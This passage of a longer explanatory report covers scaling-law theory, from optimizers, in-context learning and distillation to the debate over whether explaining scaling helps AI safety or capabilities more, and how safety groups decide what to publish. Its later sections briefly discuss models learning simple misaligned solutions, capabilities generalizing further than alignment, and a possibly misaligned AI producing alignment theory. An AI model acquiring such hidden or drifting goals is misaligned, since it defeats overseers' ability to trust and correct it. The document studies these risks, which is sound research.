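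Whether ADANA's lead over AdamW grew with model size depended on how strongly the researchers damped the momentum. They chose the strength by experiment, because theory gives the best value only for simpler models. With a different value, ADANA still beat AdamW, but its lead shrank as the models grew.

The main tests also used small batches of about 65,000 tokens, whereas Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Larger batches give less noisy gradients, so averaging over a long history may help less. Preliminary tests with larger batches suggest that the gain can persist if developers readjust the damping, but Ferbach and colleagues haven't yet shown that it keeps growing with model size at those batch sizes.

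## Getting large-model abilities into small models

A developer could try to give a small model an ability that normally appears only in large ones, instead of making the whole scaling curve steeper. Murfet has suggested that a better theory might make this possible, and pointed to experiments in which certain kinds of training data produced in-context learning. In practice, small models have improved mostly because developers trained them on more and better text or had them imitate larger models.

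### The data behind in-context learning

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues produced in-context learning in a transformer with 12 layers and a width of 64. Its layers have only about 600,000 parameters in total, not counting the separate network that processed the images.

The data were handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence contained eight characters with their labels, then a ninth character whose label the model had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorize the labels. If the ninth character also appeared among the first eight, the model could instead copy the label from there.

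The researchers then tested the model on two characters that it had never seen, which they labelled 0 and 1 at random. The model saw four labelled examples of each character before it had to label a new example. Memorized labels don't help on this test, so a model without in-context learning would be right only half the time.

In-context learning needed training data in which the same character appeared several times in a sequence. The data also had to contain many different characters, each of them rare. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images, strengthened in-context learning. So did varying a character's label between sequences, and showing the model drawings by different people instead of identical copies. All these changes make it harder to memorize labels or more useful to look them up in the context.

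Most of the models learned either to memorize or to use the context, but not both. But when the characters' frequencies were inversely proportional to their rank, as word frequencies roughly are, the model memorized the common characters and used the context for unfamiliar ones. Chan and colleagues warn that the best exponent for the frequency distribution may depend on the training setup. The architecture mattered too, since LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks of the same size never did better than chance on the in-context test.

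In-context learning doesn't always last. Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reports that in much longer runs in the same setting, in-context learning faded and memorization replaced it while the loss kept falling. This happened even when the context always contained the answer. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) suggests this happens because the model eventually sees enough examples of each rare item to memorize it.

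By that reasoning, the ability should last longer if the training data keeps introducing new items, as large collections of text do. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) imitates an endless supply of new items by giving rare tokens new random vectors in every batch, which stops the model from memorizing them.

Other work has moved closer to real language. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) uses two finer measures than burstiness, the frequency and reliability of repeated word pairs, to predict how strong a model's induction heads will become. On real language tasks, *Contrast Matters* (2026) finds that the examples in a context must also differ from one another. Otherwise, a model may learn to copy whatever labels it sees without checking which example is relevant.

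These results show that the right data can produce a simple form of in-context learning in a very small network, but not that such a network could learn a new programming language from a manual in its prompt, which would require many other skills.

### Training on a narrow set of skills

The quanta theory suggests that a developer could build a small, strong coding model by training it only on code. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model that needs only a tenth of a large model's skills should need only a tenth of its parameters.

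This works best if networks learn skills independently. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) suggests that they nearly do when some skills are much more common than others, because a network finishes learning the common ones before it makes much progress on the rest.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found a case in which narrow training fails. They extended the odd-or-even problem that Michaud had used to test the quanta theory to include four simple tasks, each involving four bits, and a composite task involving all 16 bits.

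When the training data included the simple tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite one, but none of the 40 trained on the composite task alone did, even after 2 billion examples. This is probably because a network can solve the four simple tasks in its first layer and combine the answers in its second, whereas finding the rule for 16 bits directly is extremely hard. Networks with only one hidden layer learned more slowly, and 19 of 40 succeeded. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) uses the same idea in a theory of language models, in which a model can't learn a skill until it has learned all its prerequisites.

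A narrow model may therefore need broader training than its final task suggests, but it doesn't necessarily need to learn everything that a general model learns. In this experiment, four simple tasks were enough. The prerequisites of good programming are much harder to identify. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't have to learn from a broad collection of text.

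A developer could instead train a general model and then remove the parts that a particular job doesn't need. This would work well only if different skills sat in different parts of the network. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated composite tasks, then removed as many neurons as they could while preserving one of the tasks. With a little more training, they could often still recover some performance on the other task. How much the two skills overlapped varied greatly between networks. Adding a penalty that pushed all the weights of unneeded neurons towards zero separated the two skills much better.

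They then tried to make a small model for Python code. They removed neurons and other components from Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters, and trained what was left on Python. For a given size and amount of new data, this gave a lower loss than training a small model from scratch or training one to imitate a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. However, the cut-down model had an advantage in this comparison because it kept some of what it had learned from its original training data. Removing components at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least important for Python, so the experiment supports reusing a general model but doesn't show that anyone can find and extract its Python skills. The researchers didn't tune their training settings for each size or check what the smaller models could still do outside Python.

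### Learning from a larger model

Distillation trains a small "student" model to match the predictions of a "teacher", which is usually larger. Ordinary text shows the student only which token came next. The teacher provides a probability for every token in the vocabulary, including plausible alternatives that the text didn't use.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how much this helps, using students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Their formula has the form

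L_S = L_T + g × (A/N^a + B/D^b)^c,

where L_S and L_T are the losses of the student and the teacher, N is the student's size and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The other constants come from fitting the formula to the results. The factor g depends on the teacher's loss and on the loss that the student would have reached by ordinary training. The teacher's own size and training data matter only through its loss.

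A better teacher lowers L_T but raises g, because its predictions are harder for the student to imitate. Beyond some point, g rises by more than L_T falls, and a better teacher produces a worse student, an effect called the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that the gap depends on how well the two models can learn, not just on their sizes. Their formula predicted losses to within about 1%, even for models stronger than those used to fit it.

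| Situation | Better choice |
|---|---|
| A teacher exists, and the student's budget is limited | Distillation |
| A teacher exists, and the student has ample text and compute | Ordinary training, which catches up or wins |
| The developer must train a teacher for a single student | Ordinary training |
| The developer must train a teacher but will use it for many students or as a product | Possibly distillation, if each student's budget is limited |

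Ordinary training catches up with distillation at a smaller training budget when the student is smaller, so distillation is least likely to help the smallest models. It can help a small model reach the limit set by its size sooner, but it doesn't remove that limit. With enough data and compute, distillation can't achieve a lower loss than ordinary training.

The teacher's predictions also take compute. Training a student with a billion parameters takes about 6 billion operations per token, and running a teacher with 8 billion parameters on the same token takes another 16 billion. Distillation therefore saves compute only if it reduces the number of training tokens by a factor of more than 3.7. A developer who trains several students can store the predictions and reuse them.

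### Longer training and selected text

Developers can also train a small model on far more tokens than is compute-optimal, because running a popular language model usually costs much more than training it, as Busbridge and colleagues note. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 20 billion parameters could match Chinchilla's loss after about 16 trillion tokens. Training it would take 3.3 times as much compute as training Chinchilla, but generating each token would take less than a third as much.

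The same formula sets a limit on this method. A model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could not match Chinchilla's loss, however much text it trained on, because its size penalty alone would be too large. Liu and Gore's formula puts the limit at about 6 billion. Better text or a better architecture could lower both figures.

Microsoft's Phi models are the best-known attempt to give small models the abilities of large ones by training them on better text. Microsoft trained them on selected web pages and on textbook-style text written by other models. *Logical Structure as Knowledge* (2025) cites the Phi models to support the idea that reasoning depends less on the amount of text than on its concentration of logical content. Experiments by Mohri and colleagues give some reason to expect selection to help small models most, since the larger models they tested learned more from poor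 text. But if the selected text resembles the questions on standard tests, a model's scores may improve more than its general ability.

### The trend in ability per parameter

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tries to measure how quickly small models are improving. It defines a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need to get the same test scores. For example, a 4-billion-parameter model has a density of 3 if it performs as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model.

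They calculated the density of 29 open models from results on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. The first LLaMA model, released in February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3 the following year. The journal version covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* (2025).

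Much of this increase may come from longer training. Xiao and colleagues attribute it largely to more and better data. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as one with 23 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion. The smaller model's density would be 2.9 with no improvement in the text or the architecture, but training it would take about five times as much compute. Density measures ability per parameter, so longer training raises it even when the model learns less from each unit of compute.

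Xiao and colleagues suggest that developers are raising the parameter exponent, but didn't measure the newer models' exponents. A lower coefficient or longer training would also increase the density. Their comparison of compressed models with the originals is more informative. Of the models made by distilling or pruning a larger one, only Gemma-2-9B had a higher density than the original. Xiao and colleagues think the others may not have trained for long enough after compression.

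The tests are another weakness. Some developers include practice questions in the training data, and test questions can leak into it by accident. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this can inflate the densities. The effect is hard to predict. *The Contamination Paradox* describes evidence that leaked questions generally raise scores but make little difference in models trained far past the compute-optimal point. The team behind the densing law also develops MiniCPM, the source of the reference models and some of the highest densities.

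Extending the trend far would be unwise. Doubling every 3.5 months for three years would increase density by a factor of more than 1,000, so a model with about 56 million parameters would match a 2023 model with 70 billion. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives a much more modest example of progress on reasoning tests, in which a 2026 model with 7 billion parameters matches a 2023 model with 70 billion, a tenfold improvement.

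More recent figures come from AIMultiple's *intelligence density* (2026), an industry analyst's index of 99 models released up to October 2026. It divides test scores by the resources a model uses, including active parameters, training compute and price. The index rose from 100 in 2023 to 715 in 2025 and 1,468 in 2026, roughly doubling in the last year. But the growth depends heavily on which tests are used. From 2024 to 2025, the index rose by 48% on standard tests and by 361% on advanced ones. Because it combines several resources, the index also can't separate improvements in small models from lower prices.

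### What small models can't hold

Facts don't compress well, though reasoning may. A model can calculate the product of two numbers instead of memorizing it, but it has to memorize the year an obscure museum opened. Li cites estimates that a transformer can store about 2 to 3.6 bits of information per parameter. Storing one year out of a possible 500 takes about 9 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could store about 220 million such dates if it stored nothing else.

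To see whether newer models store facts more efficiently, Li asked open models 1,400 questions, ranging from common knowledge to the work of little-known researchers. The share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. If factual knowledge had followed the densing law, the share at a given size would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 models, the measured increase was 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

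Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan, in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that about 9% of the questions in the first version of this study were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that the scoring code didn't match the paper's description. Correcting these problems greatly changed Li's estimates of the sizes of closed models, such as GPT-5.5. Li accepted the criticism and explained that an AI agent had helped produce the whole study in about four days. But the finding that factual recall hadn't improved at a given model size held in every check Sturgeon and Chan tried. They point out that this finding doesn't refute the densing law for other abilities, though they call the densing law paper "very suspect" without giving reasons.

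This limit also applies to mixture-of-experts models. Li found that their knowledge depended more on the total number of parameters than on the number used for each token. A small model can avoid storing rare facts by looking them up. Li cites earlier work in which retrieving documents let models answer obscure questions that they couldn't answer from memory. In-context learning is especially valuable here because the model has to use text it has never seen.

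Interference between features also raises the loss of narrow networks. By Liu and Gore's formula, a width of 2,048 adds 0.186 nats, slightly more than Chinchilla's entire reducible loss of 0.181, and more training doesn't reduce this penalty. But that figure is an average over general text, and a specialized model that needed no more features than it had dimensions could avoid the interference. Such a model is hard to build in practice, and Michaud's results suggest this is because a narrow skill can depend on many others.

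### How much came from scaling theory

Theories of why scaling laws hold have contributed little to better small models so far. Fitted formulas have been more useful. Developers can use them to decide how long to train a small model and whether to distil a larger one, without knowing where the exponents come from. Theory made a more direct contribution through muP, which Busbridge and colleagues used to carry learning rates from one model size to another.

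Chan and colleagues based their experiments on known statistics of language and on earlier work in which researchers had deliberately trained networks to learn from a few examples. Theory came later. For example, *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* describes a model of induction heads that has only three parameters and responds to the same properties of the data as Chan's transformer did. To use such a theory as Murfet hopes, a developer would have to calculate which data produce a more valuable ability, such as planning or mathematical reasoning, and then show that a small model trained on those data acquires and keeps that ability.

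## The argument over whether scaling theory helps safety or capabilities more

If a theory let developers identify which training data produce planning or mathematical reasoning, safety researchers might also use it to identify which data produce honesty or deception. Murfet described both possibilities in a comment on Hoogland's January 2023 essay about singular learning theory. He wrote that better theory could raise scaling exponents, or let developers engineer the abilities of large models in smaller systems. It could also show which structures form inside a model during training and persist as models grow. Safety researchers want to know this for alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want.

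His case for doing the research despite the danger has four premises:

1. Scaling laws, and the abilities that appear with scale, have an explanation that researchers can find.
2. Developers can build dangerously capable AI without that explanation, although it might help them.
3. Nobody can reliably align such AI without understanding it much better.
4. Explaining scaling laws would provide some of that understanding.

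Murfet concluded that "we have to take some risks". He compared scaling theory to thermodynamics. Engineers built steam engines without thermodynamics, but it helped them make further progress once the engines had become too big and complex to improve by tinkering. He wrote that a locomotive doesn't require thermodynamics but a rocket probably does. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, is like a locomotive, developers will build it with or without a theory of scaling. If it is like a rocket, they might need the theory, and Murfet thought that working on the theory would then probably do more harm than good.

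### Four cases

In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a May 2024 episode of his podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan reduced the decision to whether further progress in capabilities needs new theory and whether alignment needs it. Murfet agreed with this framing.

| | Alignment needs new theory | Alignment doesn't need new theory |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities don't need new theory | Work on theory | Compare how much theory speeds up each |
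| Capabilities need new theory | Compare how much theory speeds up each | Avoid theory |

Suppose, for example, that dangerous AI is ten years away and a reliable method of alignment is twelve years away. If a theory brings dangerous AI forward by one year and alignment by four, alignment arrives a year before dangerous AI instead of two years after it. If the theory brings both forward by two years, alignment still arrives two years too late, and people have two years less to prepare. If neither capabilities nor safety work needs theory, it matters less which one theory helps more, and safety researchers may have better uses for their time.

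Murfet told Filan that progress in capabilities had so far needed essentially no theory. He thought deep learning had succeeded because it was in some sense easy, and that this success might lead people to underestimate alignment, which could be a different kind of problem. He didn't think experiments had contributed much to alignment, but said the large laboratories might prove him wrong. He also said it would be embarrassing to face catastrophe and then learn that a fairly small number of people could have prevented it by thinking hard for a few years.

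He would reconsider if capabilities reached a plateau and theory looked likely to end it, especially if experimental work on alignment was going well. By late 2026 there was no such plateau. The history of training methods also supports his view of capabilities, since the largest known gains came from trial and error. But the four cases bear only on whether theory is necessary, and theory could still save developers time even if they don't need it.

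### Whether alignment needs a theory

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues, 2025) uses the steam engine to argue for the safety benefits of theory. It argues that practical experience is enough under familiar conditions, but that theory becomes critical when a technology operates far outside them. In his talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland gives the example of a passenger steamboat whose boiler exploded at Norwich in 1817, killing ten people. A parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron instead of cast iron, safety valves and pressure tests, decades before thermodynamics was developed.

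This history supports the argument less than it may seem to, because the committee's practical remedies didn't have to wait for a theory. Engineers could also learn from each explosion, which won't always be possible with AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) that people can't tolerate even one existential catastrophe, because it is permanent by definition. The better reason to want a theory is that it might predict how a system will behave in conditions nobody can safely test.

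Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for concern. Developers align models mainly by choosing training data, such as examples of good answers or human judgements of which answer is better. But two models can do equally well on those data and behave differently elsewhere. By the free energy formula, a Bayesian learner even prefers a simple, misaligned solution to the complex one that the data were meant to teach as long as

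n/log n < (difference in learning coefficient)/(difference in loss),

where n is the number of examples. If the intended solution lowers the loss by 0.001 nats per example but has a learning coefficient 100 higher, the learner prefers the simpler one until it has seen about 1.4 million examples.

The evidence for this so far comes only from small experiments that didn't involve human values. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite work by Carroll and colleagues on transformers that learned linear rules from examples in their prompts. During ordinary training, the models first approached a simple solution that worked on new rules, then moved to a more complex one that relied on memorizing the training rules. The simpler solution was better here, so a preference for simplicity doesn't always work against developers.

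Murfet worries more about what happens when the data changes after training. He told Filan that patterns which explain many observations, such as arithmetic, may become more deeply embedded in a model than the behaviour developers add at the end of training. If the data then changes, the model might keep its abilities and lose its alignment. Murfet credits this view to the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who summed it up as capabilities generalizing further than alignment. To test it, researchers would need to measure how well different internal structures survive a change in the data, and Murfet said this work was still at an early stage.

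Other researchers think existing methods may be enough. As Filan understands them, optimists such as Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope think that the key to alignment is already in the data and that developers only need to find a way to use it. Other critics doubt that anyone can understand neural networks well enough for safety. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer that interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, has already found meaningful structure in large models, but they admit that the necessary degree of understanding may be out of reach.

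That possibility is a serious problem for Murfet's argument. A scaling exponent describes an average over all text, but alignment may depend on a few particular structures in one model. Researchers could therefore learn how to steepen the scaling curve long before they can say anything reliable about a model's goals.

### What safety has gained so far

A good theory of scaling could help safety researchers forecast a model's abilities before training, detect abrupt changes during training, and apply what they learn about small models to large ones.

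Forecasts would be valuable because an ability can appear with little warning. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes how accurately GPT-3 models of different sizes added three-digit numbers. Those with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time. A model with 13 billion was right 8% of the time, and one with 175 billion was right 80% of the time. Even if all-or-nothing scoring accounts for part of the jump, a developer who tested only the smaller models would have had little reason to expect it. If the ability had been dangerous, safety researchers would have wanted a forecast before anyone trained the largest model.

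In the best forecast of this kind, researchers can predict the strength of a simple mechanism, the induction head, from repeated word pairs in the training text. No one has used the theories described here to forecast an ability such as hacking or deception before training.

Work on warnings during training is also at an early point. Hoogland and colleagues found that a small language model developed in stages, which suggests that internal changes could give advance warning of a new ability. But in 2024 Murfet told Filan that it was still unclear whether such stages matter in very large models. An alarm based on the standard estimate of the learning coefficient would also be unreliable, given the problems that Ji and colleagues found with that estimate in a model with a billion parameters.

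Groups of tokens identified in a very small Pythia model also tended to behave alike in larger ones, which is further evidence that findings can carry over between model sizes. Murfet thinks such regularities matter a great deal. If the aspects of intelligence relevant to alignment are universal, meaning that they arise for the same basic reasons in many kinds of system, researchers can study them now and expect the results to hold for future models. Otherwise, he wrote, people have to get lucky and stay lucky as the systems grow. The token groups are a modest example, because they don't reveal anything about a model's goals.

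Whether explaining scaling laws would help with any of this depends on the explanation. Murfet suspects that scaling laws come from phase transitions in which new structures, such as concepts, emerge. The theory of quanta fits this idea, since each small fall in the loss would correspond to a skill that researchers could look for. Liu and Gore's theory fits it poorly, because if exponents are the same for almost any text, they reveal little about what a model has learned. Their theory may help interpretability researchers, who have to separate overlapping features, but so far it is more useful to developers.

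Singular learning theory is closer to what safety researchers need, but it may not describe real networks accurately. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that the theory's approximations can be very far off when a network with many parameters is trained on finite data.

### Side effects on capabilities

Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to avoid work that also makes models more capable in general. They point out that greater intelligence has mixed effects on safety, because a more intelligent model may make fewer mistakes but can also do more harm. They also think safety researchers don't need to advance capabilities to study future risks, because many safety problems are neglected and other people will improve the models anyway. Some organizations argue that they should race ahead because they have the best motives, but Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that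 anyone could reliably sustain a large lead, and think the resources might do more good in safety research.

Some researchers recommend measuring a method's effect on general ability as well as on safety. Their example is anomaly detection, the ability to recognize inputs unlike the training data. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at it, but some methods improve it with little effect on accuracy. Those methods make models safer than ordinary progress alone would.

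This test is easier to apply to a method than to a theory. Estimating a learning coefficient doesn't make a model more capable, so it would pass. The optimizer ADANA, which grew out of scaling theory, would fail because it lets developers train better models with the same compute. But a theorem may lead to methods of both kinds, perhaps years later. Murfet told Filan that his group favours lines of research with a good balance of benefits, but that he has no systematic way to judge this. He warned that his assessment might look foolish within six months, because one theoretical insight can explain many things at once.

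The two effects may also be impossible to separate. In his talk, Hoogland says that "alignment techniques are capability techniques" because they are existing training methods applied to different data. For example, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can teach reasoning if the rewards come from automatically checking mathematical answers, or teach a model to behave as people want if they come from human preferences. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hope for a science of "pattern engineering" that would let developers choose data to produce particular structures in a model. Developers could use it to instil honesty or to build a large model's abilities into a small one.

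A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, a 2023 forum post, compared understanding neural networks to nuclear physics, where the same quantum mechanics underlies both reactors and bombs. On this view, anyone who understands neural networks well enough to align them will also know how to improve them. The commenter added that even if some insights helped alignment more than capabilities, researchers might recognize them only years later.

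Safety-motivated research has inspired at least one new architecture. According to *Interpretability externalities case study*, the designers of H3, a language model architecture from December 2022, credited Anthropic's research on induction heads as an inspiration. H3 uses state-space models, which process long texts with less computation than attention does. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation for attention but only slightly more than doubles it for H3.

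In the comments on that post, one researcher said they knew of no capability advance of this kind that had contributed to the best models. Another replied that interpretability had produced just as few improvements in alignment, and that more papers used it to improve capabilities than alignment. The clearest exception the second researcher knew of was steering a model by adding a chosen vector to its internal activations. Scaling theory has a similar record. It has given developers a few useful methods and safety researchers some promising measurements, but it hasn't greatly changed either field.

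Even the empirical scaling laws affected capabilities, by attracting money rather than by improving algorithms. Ganguli and colleagues argued in 2022 that predictable improvements made large models a less risky investment and so encouraged companies to build them. Accurate forecasts of particular abilities could have a similar effect, because a company would have more reason to pay for a model if it knew in advance that a model of that size would have a profitable skill.

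### Whether laboratories would find the same results anyway

Safety researchers do less harm by finding a result first if laboratories would soon discover it themselves. Murfet made this argument to Filan, saying that if AI can become dangerous without much deeper insight, capabilities would reach that point anyway, so theoretical research would add little to the danger.

A commenter on *Interpretability externalities case study* suggested another reason why the same discovery could help alignment more than capabilities, even though more people work on capabilities. Capabilities may be easier to improve than alignment because there are many ways to improve them, so one more would add little. Finding a workable approach to alignment could help enormously if hardly anyone knows one.

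A better exponent might be an exception, because few people know how to obtain one and its benefit would increase as models grew. If a developer's training compute grows fourfold each year, a method that reduces the compute needed by a constant factor of 1.4 brings each result forward by about three months. Raising the compute exponent from 1/6 to 1/5 would let the developer halve the reducible loss six months sooner, and cut it to a tenth about 20 months sooner. But if another laboratory would have made the same discovery three months later, the first discovery speeds up progress by at most about three months.

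It is hard to say how long such a delay would be. Liu and Gore publish theories of scaling along with possible ways to improve the exponents, and a laboratory could still try these ideas if one safety group avoided the subject. The group's avoidance would make more difference if a result depended on rare expertise, such as the algebraic geometry behind singular learning theory.

Participants in the 2023 discussion disagreed about whether a modest speed-up in capabilities would be acceptable. One commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* guessed that the research community's norms could change the speed of capabilities progress by about 10%, which might change the chance of human extinction by 0.1% to 1%, depending on how dangerous AI is. Another participant quoted the writer 1a3orn, who would accept capabilities being six months further along in five years if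 everyone then had good tools for looking inside their models. That is also a speed-up of about 10%, so the disagreement is mainly over what people would get in return.

In the same discussion, James Payor was less hopeful about the benefits. In his experience, researchers understand their networks a little better, then someone uses that understanding to design a better architecture or scale up, which produces a new, more complicated network. 1a3orn's trade would be worthwhile only if developers used the new tools to make models safer and the tools kept working on later models.

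A mathematician from the University of Melbourne made a different counterfactual argument in that thread. Academics recruited to work on alignment would probably choose dual-use topics, but this could still be better than what they do now. Many such academics will publish something anyway, and some already write papers that improve capabilities. The argument is weaker for safety researchers, who might otherwise work on problems with few side effects.

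### When AI does part of the research

In 2024 Murfet told Filan that he had found it hard to continue his earlier mathematical work. He expected AI systems would one day do such work in seconds for a few cents. As of late 2026, AI can prove some theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and it does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research. If a shortage of mathematicians has held back scaling theory, it may not for much longer.

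AI laboratories are well placed to benefit because their AI systems could take a theory such as Liu and Gore's, work out which changes to a network might improve the scaling exponent, write the code and run the first tests. Compute would still limit them, because a design with a better exponent can look worse in small experiments. Putting theory into practice would therefore speed up most for developers who can afford large tests.

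Automation also works best when a computer can score the results. Researchers can measure whether a new optimizer lowers the loss for a given amount of compute, but they have no comparable measure of whether a model has the right goals. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem about alignment follows from its assumptions, but not that those assumptions hold for a real language model. The errors in Li's AI-assisted study of factual knowledge showed that automated experiments need checking too. Unless safety researchers find better ways to measure success, automation is likely to help capabilities more.

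If AI systems can rediscover a missing theory quickly, avoiding the subject delays capabilities by less time, even if progress does reach a plateau. But faster research also gets more done each month, so a short delay could become more valuable. The same systems might develop a theory of alignment, which would make human work on it less urgent. Safety researchers would still need some way to judge that theory before relying on it, especially if the AI that produced it might be misaligned.

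The newest training methods use reinforcement learning, which makes the value of scaling theory harder to estimate for both safety and capabilities. Most theories of scaling assume a fixed source of text or images, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning a model's own actions help determine its training data. A better exponent for predicting text might therefore improve an AI agent's abilities less than a chatbot's, and a theory of how text shapes a model might miss goals that the agent acquires later through rewards.

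Solving some theoretical problems would benefit safety more clearly. Murfet told Filan that nobody knew why the usual sampling method gave accurate learning coefficients, even for simple linear networks. An AI system might prove when the method works and when it fails. Such a proof would do little to lower a model's loss, but safety researchers could use it to judge whether to trust their measurements of larger models.

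## How safety researchers decide what to publish

The decision to publish a proof of when the usual sampling method works would be easy. Most results in scaling theory are harder to judge, and researchers have to decide what to do with them long before anyone knows how developers will use them.

### The choices and their costs

A researcher whose result might help both safety and capabilities can do more than publish it or keep it secret.

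| Choice | What it may achieve | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | Others can check the result and build on it | Developers can use it at once, and nobody can take it back |
| Delay | Safety researchers have time to use it first | Other safety groups have less time to build on it |
| Leave out details | Developers have to repeat part of the work | So does anyone who wants to check it |
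| Share with a few | Trusted colleagues can criticize it and use it | Every additional person makes a leak more likely |
| Do not pursue it | The researcher doesn't add to the danger | Nobody gets the safety benefit either |

Delaying publication does little good if another group is about to publish the same result. But a researcher who expects others to find the result anyway can wait for them to publish it and then build on it openly, with little loss.

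Leaving out details works better for methods than for theories. The optimizer ADANA, for example, kept its growing lead over AdamW only with the right amount of damping, which its designers found by experiment. If they had left that setting out, other developers would have had to search for it. A theory of exponents often has nothing comparable to remove, because its result is a one-line formula.

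### From secrecy to publication by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, is one of the oldest organizations working on AI risk. Its *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) announced that most new results would stay internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

MIRI was looking for clearer concepts about AI and alignment, and it didn't focus on neural networks. But its main worry applies to scaling theory too, because people can't easily predict where a basic insight will lead. MIRI compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound to show how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing something like it would be safe. Probability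 theory can't classify photographs by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. A reliable error estimate for the learning coefficient would be like interval arithmetic, while a theory of what sets the scaling exponents is closer to probability theory.

MIRI also expected its researchers to think better in private. Many of them avoided ideas whose effect on capabilities they hadn't yet considered, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion secret. The policy let them develop an idea before assessing whether it was too dangerous to release. MIRI thought outsiders would lose little in the meantime, and compared its early results to Faraday's journals, which most scientists could ignore until Maxwell turned the ideas in them into equations.

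MIRI's nondisclosure policy made it harder to recruit researchers, get outside criticism and show donors what they were paying for. MIRI expected these difficulties to be substantial. In December 2020 it announced that the research programme it had been keeping private had largely failed. Because little of the work was public, other researchers could not learn much from the failure.

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, wrote much more detailed rules. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covered information that could speed up the development of AGI. Staff had to label every project secret, private or public. They could discuss secret projects only with named individuals, and private ones only with particular groups. Any new project that might conceivably improve capabilities was supposed to start as secret. Publishing a private project required the agreement of all its members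 and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company.

The policy's examples of dangerous information include new code for training networks faster and any "new specific theory" that leads to faster training, which would cover some theories of scaling. Another example is the fact that Conjecture was using a technique someone else had already published, since revealing this could draw attention to the technique.

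Conjecture used a calculation to explain why it didn't share secrets with its whole staff. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all 30 do so is only 21%. Even at 99% each, the chance is 74%. Conjecture's policy is much less specific about how to judge whether an idea is dangerous, and leaves that to the project's leader and a coordinator, who was Conjecture's chief executive.

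When Timaeus launched in October 2023, it acknowledged that progress in singular learning theory might speed up capabilities, and promised to have "institutional forms" for managing this risk by the end of its current round of research. It didn't mention them in a progress report four months later or in its review of 2024. It could have had internal rules without describing them, but Murfet, whom the launch announcement named as research director, still had no systematic way to weigh benefits against dangers when he spoke to Filan in May 2024.

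Timaeus and its collaborators published their papers and a software package for applying their methods, and gave talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. The companies training the largest models may need such talks to use the research for safety, but they are also the best placed to use it for capabilities.

Timaeus has since joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to form Resolution, a nonprofit that hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Murfet is one of its founders. The newsletter Import AI (2026) covered its launch in June 2026, when it was called Sequent. Resolution plans to publish openly and quickly by default, partly because this makes it easier to work with other organizations. Publication is "subject to dual-use review", but Resolution doesn't explain in its announcement who will do the review or what kind of result would fail.

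Resolution has a stronger reason to publish than MIRI had, because it wants other people to apply its results soon. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that he hopes to show the large laboratories which alignment methods fail and which work, so that they can try to replicate the successes on their own systems. Resolution could share some results with them privately, but smaller safety groups would then miss out.

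The new organization, Resolution, also includes people who continue MIRI's line of research. One of them, Gillen, writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that before joining he worried that Resolution's plan to automate alignment research could lead to work that improves AI in general. His best guess is that Resolution will use existing AI systems well without making them more capable, but he doesn't want his team's arrival to count as an endorsement of everything it does. Resolution plans to publish some of its future discussions on this. Automation could also strain the dual-use review, because reviewers would have to assess many more results or spend less time on each.

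### What the laboratories publish

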